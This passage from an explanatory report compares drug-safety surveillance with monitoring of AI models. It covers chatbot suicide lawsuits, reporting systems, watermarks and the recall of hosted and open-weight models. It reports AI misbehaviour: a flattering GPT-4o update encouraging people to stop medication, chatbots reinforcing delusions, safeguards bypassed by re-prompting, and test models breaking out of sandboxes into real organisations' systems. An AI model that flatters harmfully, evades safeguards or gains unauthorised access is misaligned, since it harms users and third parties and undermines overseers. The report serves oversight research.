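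OpenAI had the conversations, and the parents knew their son had died. They connected the two by searching his devices, and they say ChatGPT's role would otherwise have stayed hidden. Parents who could not unlock the phone, or did not think to look, would not have known to report it.

OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same log. In a November 2025 court filing reported by Insurance Journal (2025), it argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or people he trusted more than 100 times. It also cited his statements that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for several years and that people he turned to had ignored him. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, adds that the teenager had described having suicidal thoughts from the age of 11 and had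 said that a larger dose of medication made his depression worse.

Both counts could be accurate. A chatbot can refer someone to a helpline a hundred times and still give him dangerous answers in between. OpenAI's evidence for other causes comes largely from what a distressed teenager typed, whereas a drug assessor would ask his doctor for the medical history. The logs are under seal, so outsiders cannot check what either side selected from them. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that such cases involve private information and require sensitivity.

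### Lawsuits as a source of evidence

A lawsuit can combine a known outcome with the full text of the exposure, which neither a log nor an ordinary drug report does. Courts can compel a company to hand over records that it would not publish. Thubron counted seven further suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025. By February 2026 a San Francisco court was coordinating twelve, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the litigation also names Microsoft, and that in August the judge approved a group of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side.

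These cases are a poor guide to how often such harm occurs. Before a case is filed, a relative must find the conversation, suspect that it mattered, and find a lawyer who will take the case. Publicity also affects the number of cases, since a family that reads about one lawsuit may search a phone it otherwise wouldn't have. The increase after August 2025 could therefore reflect more harm, more awareness, or both.

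Neither a collection of transcripts nor OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis can show whether chatbots raise the number of suicides. At the worldwide rate, about 81,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect. A chatbot may also have persuaded some people to seek help, and their families have no reason to sue. But a plaintiff doesn't have to prove an effect on the whole population. The Raines claim that the product was defective and that the defect killed their son, and the log is direct evidence for at least the first claim.

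### Victims who never used the product

According to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025), OpenAI said in August 2025 that it flagged messages in which users threatened to harm others but did not refer conversations about self-harm to the police. The company can see a threat typed into its chatbot. But the person threatened has no account, or one not connected to the user's, and the chat log does not show what happens to that person unless the user writes about it.

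A federal case in San Francisco concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the suit to continue alongside related litigation in the state courts. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's suicide. The same chat log is therefore evidence for two causal claims, one of them about the death of someone who wrote none of it. Drug regulators have a similar gap, because if a driver takes a sedative, falls asleep and injures a cyclist, the hospital that treats the cyclist will not usually know about the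 sedative.

A living victim can sometimes force the company to act. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her and that it had fed his delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May. She knew who was harassing her and which chatbot he used, which few victims of crime know.

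Fraud victims usually don't know that AI was used or which system it was. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a finance employee who transferred $25 million in 2024 after a video conference with synthetic versions of colleagues. The employee, who worked in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup, had found the first message suspicious but was reassured by the familiar faces and voices on the call. The employee discovered the fraud only after making 15 transfers, by checking with head office.

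Arup knew exactly how much it had lost and roughly how the fraudsters had done it, but it would have struggled to tell which company's software produced the faces. A packet of tablets carries a brand name and a batch number, while a fake video may carry a hidden watermark if its maker adds one and the fraudsters don't remove it. The fraudsters could have used one tool for the messages, another for the voices and a third for the video. Each provider would then have received an ordinary-looking request, perhaps the same as a film studio makes when it dubs an actor. The bank had records of the transfers and the employer had the invitation to the call, but no single organisation had enough information to recognise a crime until the money was gone. A provider that searches its own traffic for linked requests, as described in the previous section, would not have found the requests made to other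 companies.

### How assessors decide whether a drug is to blame

Assessors of drug reports have a fairly standard set of questions. Many use the Naranjo scale, a 1981 questionnaire that adds or subtracts points based on ten answers. The scale adds 2 points if the event began after the patient took the drug and subtracts 1 if it began before. It subtracts 1 for a plausible alternative cause and adds 2 if assessors have ruled out other causes. It adds 1 if the patient improved after stopping the drug and 2 if the event recurred when the patient took it again. The remaining questions cover matters such as dose, earlier reports and objective evidence. A total of 9 or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and anything lower "doubtful".

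Suppose the woman's rash is a known effect of her tablet (1 point), began nine days after the first dose (2), faded when she stopped taking it (1) and was seen by her doctor (1). One point comes off because her new soap could also have caused it, so the total is 4 and the tablet is classed as a possible cause. If she can rule out the soap, the total rises to 7. If the rash also returns when she takes the tablet again, it reaches 9.

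An assessor who put the same questions to a death after chatbot use would get much less from them:

| Question | The rash | A suicide after months of chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Did the event follow the exposure? | Yes, nine days later | The death did, and the log gives the times. The suicidal thoughts may have come first |
| Could something else explain it? | The new soap | Illness, medication, events at home or school |
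| Did it stop on withdrawal? | Yes | Nobody can test this after a death |
| Did it return on re-exposure? | Doctors rarely try this on purpose | Nobody can test this after a death |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | Her doctor may have changed the dose | Use often rises before a crisis, but distress may be what drives it |

The score depends on which event the assessor chooses. If the event is Adam Raine's death, the case gets 2 points for timing and loses 1 for other possible causes, which makes ChatGPT a possible cause. If the event is his suicidal thoughts, and the assessor accepts that they began when he was 11, the total is −2 and the link is doubtful. His parents could answer that the chatbot turned old thoughts into a plan, but the scale has no question about that. A drug suspected in a suicide would score just as badly, so the difficulty comes more from the irreversible outcome than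 from the chatbot.

Withdrawal is informative when the user survives. The order that locked the alleged stalker's account could have shown whether the harassment stopped without ChatGPT, but he might open another account or use a different chatbot. Providers sometimes withdraw a model version from everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users complained that it had become absurdly flattering and even encouraged people to stop taking medicines. OpenAI reversed the update by 29 April, about a week after releasing it. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" during long conversations with ChatGPT. Reasoning from timing as a drug assessor would, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that many of these cases had been going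 on for weeks, so the late-April update could not be the whole explanation.

### What a replay cannot repeat

Unlike a drug assessor, an AI company can safely repeat the exposure. If it puts the man's question to the model a thousand times and 900 of the answers contain the dangerous dose, the model has a systematic fault. If only one answer does, the man was unlucky, although a fault that rare would still reach many people in a service as large as ChatGPT.

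Replaying a logged conversation with a newer model is accurate only up to the point where the person would have replied. Suppose engineers have a newer model answer a message that Adam Raine sent in December 2024. The new answer may be much better, but the engineers do not know what he would have written next, or whether he would have spoken to his parents that evening. A second model could simulate his replies, but nobody could check them against what he would have written.

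When a doctor gives a patient the suspect drug again, the patient's reaction can show whether the drug caused the original harm. Replaying an AI conversation repeats only the model's part. The replay can be strong evidence that the product was defective, and engineers can use it to fix the fault, but it doesn't show whether a better answer would have changed what the person did. To learn that, researchers have to find out what happened to many people who received different answers and compare the outcomes.

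### Asking people what happened

People who witness outcomes can report them. In 2025, Dai and colleagues first proposed "aggregated individual reporting", in which anyone affected by a particular AI system can describe a bad experience, and an administrator looks for patterns in the reports and acts on them. The administrator could be the provider, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a charity or a government agency. Patients and relatives could report as well as users, so the reports would cover some of the people missing from logs.

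Dai and colleagues take VAERS, the American reporting system for vaccines, as their model. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and at first the problem appeared to be general. Later analysis of the VAERS reports showed that the raised risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have found this sooner by breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start. They contrast VAERS with the American consumer-finance agency's complaints database, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned. Academics have found worrying trends in those complaints, but as far as Dai and colleagues know, the agency has not acted on the overall patterns.

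Without such a system, OpenAI quickly learned about the flattering version of GPT-4o through Twitter, where users posted their strangest examples and likes and reposts pushed the best of them to the top. Dai and colleagues note that the fault was unusually easy to publicise because it affected almost everyone and was often funny. They suspect that the Reddit accounts of delusions had less effect partly because they were individual stories on a site that does less than Twitter to combine them. OpenAI did publish estimates of possible psychosis and mania among its users later in 2025. A wrong painkiller dose would probably get less attention than either problem, since few people would share it and fewer would recognise the error.

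Dai and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in these reporting systems. Reports are one-sided because satisfied users don't file them. People may not know the system exists or may find the form too much trouble, both familiar reasons why drug reactions go unreported. Opponents of a product could also flood the system with complaints, as they do with online reviews. A provider that runs its own system may ignore what it finds, and an independent system may run out of money. They cite a now-defunct browser extension that checked whether Uber underpaid its drivers.

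The existing channels also make reporting harder than it needs to be. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 channels run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and many AI researchers who look for flaws did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had forms. Some flaws affect several companies' models, so a person who wants to notify each company may have to fill in several forms that use different categories.

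Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to improve how AI flaws are reported, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. After answering a few questions, a reporter sees only the fields that apply, six of which are required. The software then produces a standard report that the reporter can download or send to several recipients at once. The team released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes it as a demonstration that so far delivers reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet tested whether it increases the number of reports.

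A simpler form should help people who have already found a problem, but it is harder to reach a family that has not connected an event with a chatbot. FLARE-AI accepts reports of any flaw, whether or not it has hurt anyone, so a researcher who tricks a model into giving bad advice can report it the same day. Such reports are useful for fixing models, but analysts with a database full of them would learn more about what models can be made to do than about what happens to users.

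Collections of incidents have the opposite bias, because they start with harm that has already become news. The public AI Incident Database, for instance, includes OpenAI's post about its litigation as *Report 6892* (2025), filed under the incident in which 16-year-old Adam Raine allegedly received guidance from ChatGPT before his death. The case is there because his parents sued and journalists wrote about it. According to Dai and colleagues, such databases mostly contain news events involving any AI system, so analysts can count events by type but can learn little about how one model behaves.

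*The Watchtower Imperative* quotes the Stanford AI Index's yearly totals of AI incidents, which rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and calls them severe underestimates. The totals surely miss most incidents, but the rise is harder to interpret because far more people used AI over those two years and more journalists wrote about it. A single newspaper could raise the total by assigning a reporter to the subject. Without the number of uses, nobody can say whether AI became more dangerous per use.

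Hospitals are a better place to collect outcomes because their staff see the patient after the AI has been used. On 25 August 2026, ECRI (2026), an American non-profit that investigates patient safety, opened its Problem Reporting Network to errors and near misses involving AI. The network has taken reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. Reporting is free and confidential, and ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. When ECRI confirms a danger, it warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. An investigator can telephone the nurse who sent a report and ask how the patient is, which a chatbot company cannot do with an anonymous account.

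ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly hospital managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey cannot give an error rate because the sample is small and managers do not use these tools all day as other staff do.

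The 35% who were unsure are the most interesting group, because a hospital can report only the errors somebody recognises. The AI tools respondents encountered most often were scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. If a scribe leaves out a drug allergy, the note still reads well, and the doctor may sign it. If the patient later reacts to the drug, the reaction may be filed as an ordinary drug report that never mentions the AI, just as a chatbot's log may never mention the patient's illness.

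### Linking AI use to health and crime records

Researchers could avoid relying on witnesses by linking AI use to medical records, much as Sentinel links prescriptions to hospital admissions. An American insurer holds prescriptions and admissions under the same member number. But an AI account may contain little more than an email address and a telephone number, while a hospital files its patients by name, date of birth and record number. An intermediary trusted by the AI company and the hospital could match coded versions of any details that appear in both sets of records. It would miss people with several accounts and misattribute the conversations of families who share one, and these errors would tend to hide a real effect.

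The study would also have to be very large. Suppose the researchers want to know whether heavy chatbot use raises the risk of suicide, which kills about 14 in 100,000 Americans a year. If heavy use raised the rate by half, to 21, they would need to follow about 560,000 heavy users and as many light users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Even if they found a difference, they would have to rule out that it arose because lonely or depressed people use chatbots more.

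A case-control study, which starts from the deaths, needs far fewer people. Researchers compare people who died with similar people who did not, and count how many in each group had been exposed. If a fifth of the comparison group were heavy users, about 530 deaths and 530 comparisons would be enough to detect the same increase. Coroners would have to supply the names, and the provider would need records of how much each person used the service and, preferably, which topics they discussed. Deleting data after 30 days would make such a study impossible unless the provider kept a summary for longer.

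Crime records are less suited to linkage because the user and the victim are different people, and police know the offender only in cases they solve. Matching every account against arrest records would mean searching hundreds of millions of innocent people's data to find a few criminals. Adding a question to police forms would be less intrusive. Officers who examine a suspect's phone would record whether an AI tool played a part and which one, much as drug-reaction forms already have a space for other medicines the patient was taking. Officers would still miss tools that left no trace on the phone.

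The objection to linking health records with chatbot conversations is serious. People tell chatbots things they have not told a doctor or a spouse, partly because they expect nobody to connect the words with their name. A linked file would attach those words to a diagnosis. Others could also seek access to the file, since the court in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users thought they had deleted. Someone in despair who knew about the link might not write at all, and so would miss whatever help the chatbot could give. Researchers would then be missing the conversations they most wanted to study.

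Coded matching and group totals reduce the privacy risk but do not remove it, because somebody must still hold the key that connects the two sets of records. Consent is a cleaner solution, but it cannot be obtained from people who have already died. The GDPR does not protect dead people's data, although some national laws do. Dead users' conversations also often contain details about living people.

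Researchers could instead ask volunteers for consent in advance, as medical studies do. UK Biobank persuaded about half a million people to let scientists follow their health records for decades. If an AI study recruited as many, and half were heavy users, it would need a little over two years to detect the increase in suicides described above, and probably longer, because volunteers tend to be healthier than average and those in most danger may be the least likely to sign up.

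## What can be monitored or withdrawn once a model's weights are public?

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot see what people do with their copies or take them back. Hosting companies, public software repositories and people who report harm still supply some evidence, but nobody can calculate a rate from it because nobody knows how often people use the model. Withdrawal is also harder than for a drug, because a manufacturer can write to the pharmacies that bought a bad batch, while a developer usually has no list of who holds its model. However, anyone can examine and test an open-weight model without asking permission.

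### Why a downloaded model sends nothing back

A model's weights are a large file of numbers that does nothing until a separate program, the inference engine, loads it and uses the numbers to calculate the next word. The provider of a hosted model runs that program on its own computers, so every question has to reach them. With downloaded weights, the user runs the program. If the man with toothache has an open-weight model on his laptop, neither his question nor the dangerous answer leaves the laptop, and he would get the same kind of answer with the internet switched off.

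A developer could publish its own inference engine and have it send usage data back to the developer. But the weights would work in any compatible engine, and several are free to use or modify, so users who objected could switch. The developer would receive data mainly from people who didn't mind being monitored, few of whom would be planning a cyberattack.

Hardware limits private use to some extent. Google's Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each and fit on a good graphics card. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, or 500 gigabytes at the same compression, so most people who want it must use a hosting company or rent servers. But small models improve quickly. *Open-weight models*, a research collection from the institute Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics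 cards match the best AI systems within a year or less.

### Removing a model from a hub

Most developers publish weights on a model-sharing website, or hub, the largest of which is Hugging Face. Deleting a model from a hub stops new downloads there but doesn't affect copies people already have. In August 2024 the start-up Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face. Other users still had the file, and a copy was soon back on the site.

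Limiting initial access doesn't help for long either. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta still asks people for contact details before they download its later Llama models from Hugging Face, so it has a list of first recipients, roughly what a drug company knows about its wholesalers. But those recipients don't have to record who copies the files from them.

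Users also publish modified versions, made by training a model further on their own examples, compressing it, or merging it with another. A hub can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint. A popular model can have thousands of modified versions, some under names that don't mention the original. If the original gives dangerous painkiller doses, some of these versions probably do too, and the only way to find out is to test them.

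Download counts don't show how much people use a model. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had reached a billion downloads, but a billion people had not downloaded them. Hugging Face counts requests for particular files, so a server that fetches the model whenever it starts adds a download each time, while a company that copies one download to 10,000 office computers adds only one. The manufacturer of the glaucoma drop in Peru could divide its reports by doses sold because each dose can be used only once, but one copy of a model can answer a single question or ten million.

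### Recalling tablets

Suppose the manufacturer of the woman's blood-pressure tablet discovers an impurity in one batch. Every pack carries a batch number and an expiry date. The manufacturer looks up which wholesalers bought the batch, the wholesalers look up which pharmacies they supplied, and the pharmacies take the remaining stock off their shelves. If the danger is serious, the manufacturer also asks patients to stop using the tablets. It then contacts a sample of recipients to check that they received the recall notice and acted on it. In the United States the company usually does this voluntarily, because the FDA can order a recall only for certain kinds of product.

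Some of the tablets stay in use anyway. American pharmacists often repackage tablets in plain bottles without the batch number, and the woman may have since moved hers into a weekly pill box. She may also be safer if she keeps taking them for a while. When companies recalled batches of the blood-pressure drug valsartan in 2018 because they contained a probable carcinogen, the FDA told patients not to stop until they had a replacement. Nobody counts how many recalled tablets people take. But patients use them up or they expire, so a discontinued drug disappears within a few years.

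### Changing a hosted model for everyone

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, its staff could tell from early use and users' feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours to keep the service stable.

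OpenAI rolled back the ChatGPT update without users having to return anything or even know about the fault. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports widespread complaints from users, which contradicted OpenAI's evidence from before the release. The update had done well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. OpenAI had also started to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward an agreeable answer over a correct one.

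A company that hosts its model can withdraw it quickly, but may not be able to withdraw it from only some users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the model at the centre of the dispute over data retention, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that a government order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

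The government was worried because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, prompting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted its suspension order on 30 June and that access returned the next day. The new version has an additional classifier, which according to Anthropic blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had objected to the suspension as "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow flaw. But "recall" understates Anthropic's control, because it withdrew the model in an evening and returned an improved version 19 days later, which no drug company could do with every tablet it had sold.

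After a developer switches off a hosted model, users still have its answers, including any code they asked for, and another company may have trained its own model on those answers.

### Withdrawing an open-weight model

If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the government could have tried to stop further downloads from American websites, but people abroad who already had the weights could have kept using them. Anthropic's new classifier would not have worked on those copies, because it runs on Anthropic's servers.

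*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer permanently loses the ability to impose monitoring, classifiers and bans once a model's weights are public, because these all depend on control over access to the model. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, stays in the weights, but people who have them can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers didn't need to do that with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China. It occasionally refused a hacking task, and they got past this by asking again a few times.

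The developer of a faulty open-weight model can delete its own download page, publish a warning and release a corrected version. A pharmacy whose chatbot runs on the old version must hear about the correction, decide to install it and test it with its own software. Nobody has to tell the developer whether any of this has happened.

| | Drug recall | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
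| How does the company find the product? | Batch numbers and sales records | The company or its cloud partners run every copy | It can find public copies, but not private ones |
| What can it do? | Ask for the product back | Replace it, restrict it or switch it off | Publish a warning and a corrected version |
| How long does it take? | Usually days for pharmacies, longer for patients | About a day for GPT-4o | There is no date by which it is complete |
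| What stays in use? | Tablets in people's homes, until they run out or expire | No copies, though users keep past answers | Private copies and modified versions, for as long as anyone wants them |

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best hosted models are still more capable than the best open-weight ones, so a model nobody can monitor is usually not the most dangerous one available. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months since the start of the year. It measured the lag for each day up to 28 May by finding the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap in ability was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

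The estimated lag depends heavily on what "not clearly better" means. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they instead required its best-estimate score to be higher than the leader's, the lag grew to six months.

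Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this estimate of the gap may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two kinds of benchmark and suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The leading closed laboratories also don't always release their best models.

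AISI's July estimate covers only cyber skills. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and set them longer attacks on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

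The longer attacks are weaker evidence because AISI has fewer of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag could be slightly shorter. In October, Epoch AI's index of cyber skills put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two measurements use different tests, so the gap may not have widened since July.

If these estimates are roughly right, providers' monitoring of a new cyber capability gives defenders about half a year. After that, an attacker can probably run a model with a similar capability on his own servers. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but it doesn't assume that open-weight models will soon match the unusually large advances of the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

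### What can still be observed?

Many people use open-weight models through companies such as Together AI and Fireworks, which host the models and sell access, or through services run by developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Any of these hosts could log requests, use classifiers and ban customers, much as OpenAI does. Ansari cites proposals for computing companies to keep records for regulators, and finds that a platform's external controls can survive fine-tuning that removes a model's internal ones. However, his ratings cover major commercial providers, and he treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage.

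Each host has logs only for its own customers, and some offer zero data retention. An attacker banned by one host can move to another, or rent a bare server and install the model there. The server's owner then sees a paying customer and heavy GPU use, but no prompts or outputs.

A developer can't reliably extrapolate from its own service to all use of the model, because it doesn't know how many conversations private copies handle. Suppose the service handles a million conversations a day and 0.1% of them are harmful. At the same rate, private copies handling 250,000 conversations a day would bring the total to 1,250 harmful conversations, and private copies handling 10 million would bring it to 11,000. Under a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract, the provider at least knows how many conversations it can't read. The rate on private copies could also be higher, since some people choose them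 to avoid being watched.

Even without logs, researchers can learn something from what people publish. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* covers 177,436 tools for AI agents, systems that take a series of actions for a user. Developers published the tools between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets an agent connect to a calendar, a browser or a bank account. Tools that act on other systems, rather than just reading or analysing data, rose from 24% to 65% of downloads over 16 months. The number of MCP servers (the programs that supply the tools) that could make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later.

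These figures would help a regulator decide where to investigate, much as it could use sales data to see that a new drug was spreading fast. They don't show whether a payment was fraudulent or which model made it, so a regulator can't use them to distinguish open-weight models from hosted ones. About half of the downloads of action tools came from the United States and only about 5% from China. AISI thinks this partly reflects the Western users of the site that supplied the download data. This bias is a problem for monitoring open-weight models, because the strongest ones AISI tested come from Chinese companies.

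Incident reports can cover cases that no log records, if the reporter can name the model. A patient who gets a wrong dose from a pharmacy's app knows the pharmacy's name but may not know the hosting company, the firm that adapted the model, or the original developer. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that because open weights make it harder for developers to observe incidents, reporting should cover the whole chain of companies involved in a deployment. It would help if apps displayed the model's name and version, as a packet of tablets shows the drug and batch.

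A June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto particularly alarmed Matias and Zhang. Researchers there showed that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, which changed its strategy as it spread. No provider would see the requests sent to a model running locally, so the first evidence would probably come from the owners of infected machines, as the first evidence of a drug reaction comes from patients and their doctors.

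### Markers in the output

A marker in a model's output could help investigators trace the output to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method the company chose for its future models. When several words would do equally well, a model normally uses a random number to pick one. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the pick instead. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices in a text match the key.

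To simplify, suppose a text has 40 places where two words would do equally well. A text that Claude didn't write will match the key in about 20 of them. If somebody replaces half of Claude's choices with their own, about 30 will still match, and only one unmarked text in 900 has that many matches by chance. With ten such places, the same editing leaves seven or eight matches, and one unmarked text in 18 has at least eight by chance. The answer to the man with toothache would be hard to identify because it is short and its most important words are numbers, which the watermark can't change. Code also contains few free choices. A complete rewrite removes the watermark.

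A more basic obstacle with open weights is that the user controls the inference engine, which makes the random choice, and so can switch the watermark off. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), a draft of the EU's code of practice on marking AI content tried to address this by suggesting that developers of open-weight models build the mark into the weights during training, so that the model itself would favour certain patterns of words. Further training could weaken such a mark, as it can weaken refusals.

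The final code is softer. It encourages companies that supply models separately to build in marking but leaves the decision to them, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. The legal duty applies only to providers of AI systems, according to the European Commission, so it would fall on the company that builds a chatbot from an open-weight model.

Even a durable mark would help only if somebody found the text and had it checked. Anthropic currently limits detection to eligible organisations such as regulators, police and the media, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. A hospital that suspected a chatbot's advice would probably need one of them to check the text. The mark would also identify only the model, because Anthropic's watermark contains nothing about the user or the conversation.

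### The case for public weights

Anyone who downloads a model can test it as often as they like, look inside it and publish the results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They found that it was well behind the leading American models at attacking software but ahead of GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. CAISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards, but with Anthropic's cooperation. A university laboratory with no ties to Anthropic could repeat the institutes' work on Kimi K3 but couldn't inspect Fable 5's weights.

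A downloaded model also stays the same until its user changes it. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, and after OpenAI reversed it, outsiders could no longer study the faulty version in ChatGPT. If the same fault appeared in an open-weight model, researchers could still examine it years later. Hospitals and other businesses also value this stability, and AISI lists it among the benefits of open weights because no provider can alter or retire a model they depend on.

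Testing a model can't replace usage logs. Tests show what the model can do or how it answers the tester's questions, but not how many people ask it about painkillers and believe the answer. Similarly, a chemist can analyze a tablet to find out what it contains, but not how many patients get a rash from it.

But a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may have that information even if the developer does not, because it can log every exchange and compare the log with its patients' charts, as Noori and colleagues did with the BEACON alarms in Bern. A well-run hospital may learn more about its open-weight model than a chatbot company learns about the model it hosts. Like a company with customer-held storage, though, the hospital would see few cases of any rare error.

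Supporters of open weights also argue that critics should count only marginal harm, the harm beyond what people could already do with other tools. Drug regulators reason similarly when they compare a new painkiller with an old one. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic tested whether other models could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, and many less capable ones could. All the models it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, because it wanted its model back on sale, but the comparison is the right one to make. If any of those models is open-weight, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers.

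The argument is weaker for the first open-weight model to gain a new ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users in an update. A closed model might be able to do the same, but its provider could notice the requests and close the account. The marginal harm of the open-weight version therefore includes the attacks that nobody can interrupt.

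Marginal harm can also change after release. Ansari observes that a fairly modest model can become a powerful agent when engineers give it memory, tools and a program that lets it work in repeated steps. A developer might correctly judge a model harmless at release, and a year later other people's software might have made the same weights useful to criminals. A hosted provider could then change its safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model would have had to get the release decision right in advance.

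Developers could reduce this risk by running a model as a hosted service for several months before they publish the weights. The logs would reveal common faults while developers could still fix them for every user. The logs would reveal less about deliberate misuse, because an attacker who expected the weights to be published could wait for them.

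## Who examines the logs, and who must be told what they show?

A company that hosts its own model and keeps every transcript can still take months to find a serious incident. A log protects people outside the company only if the system records the event, someone notices it, someone investigates it, and the company tells the people affected, a regulator or the public. Drug manufacturers have legal duties at each step after recording, and inspectors check whether they meet them. In 2026 AI companies mostly decided for themselves how to handle these steps, and several told outsiders about incidents months after their systems had recorded them.

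### Incidents that sat in the logs

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking skills, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July and attributes it mainly to a research model that customers could not use. Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began to search its own transcripts, the stored records of what its models wrote and did during tests.

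Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Within a day, the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Claude had been told in the test instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other. Anthropic notified the firm and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic published an account on 30 July.

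Without the transcripts, those two organisations might never have learned of the break-ins. But Anthropic had the transcripts all along, and it acknowledges that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

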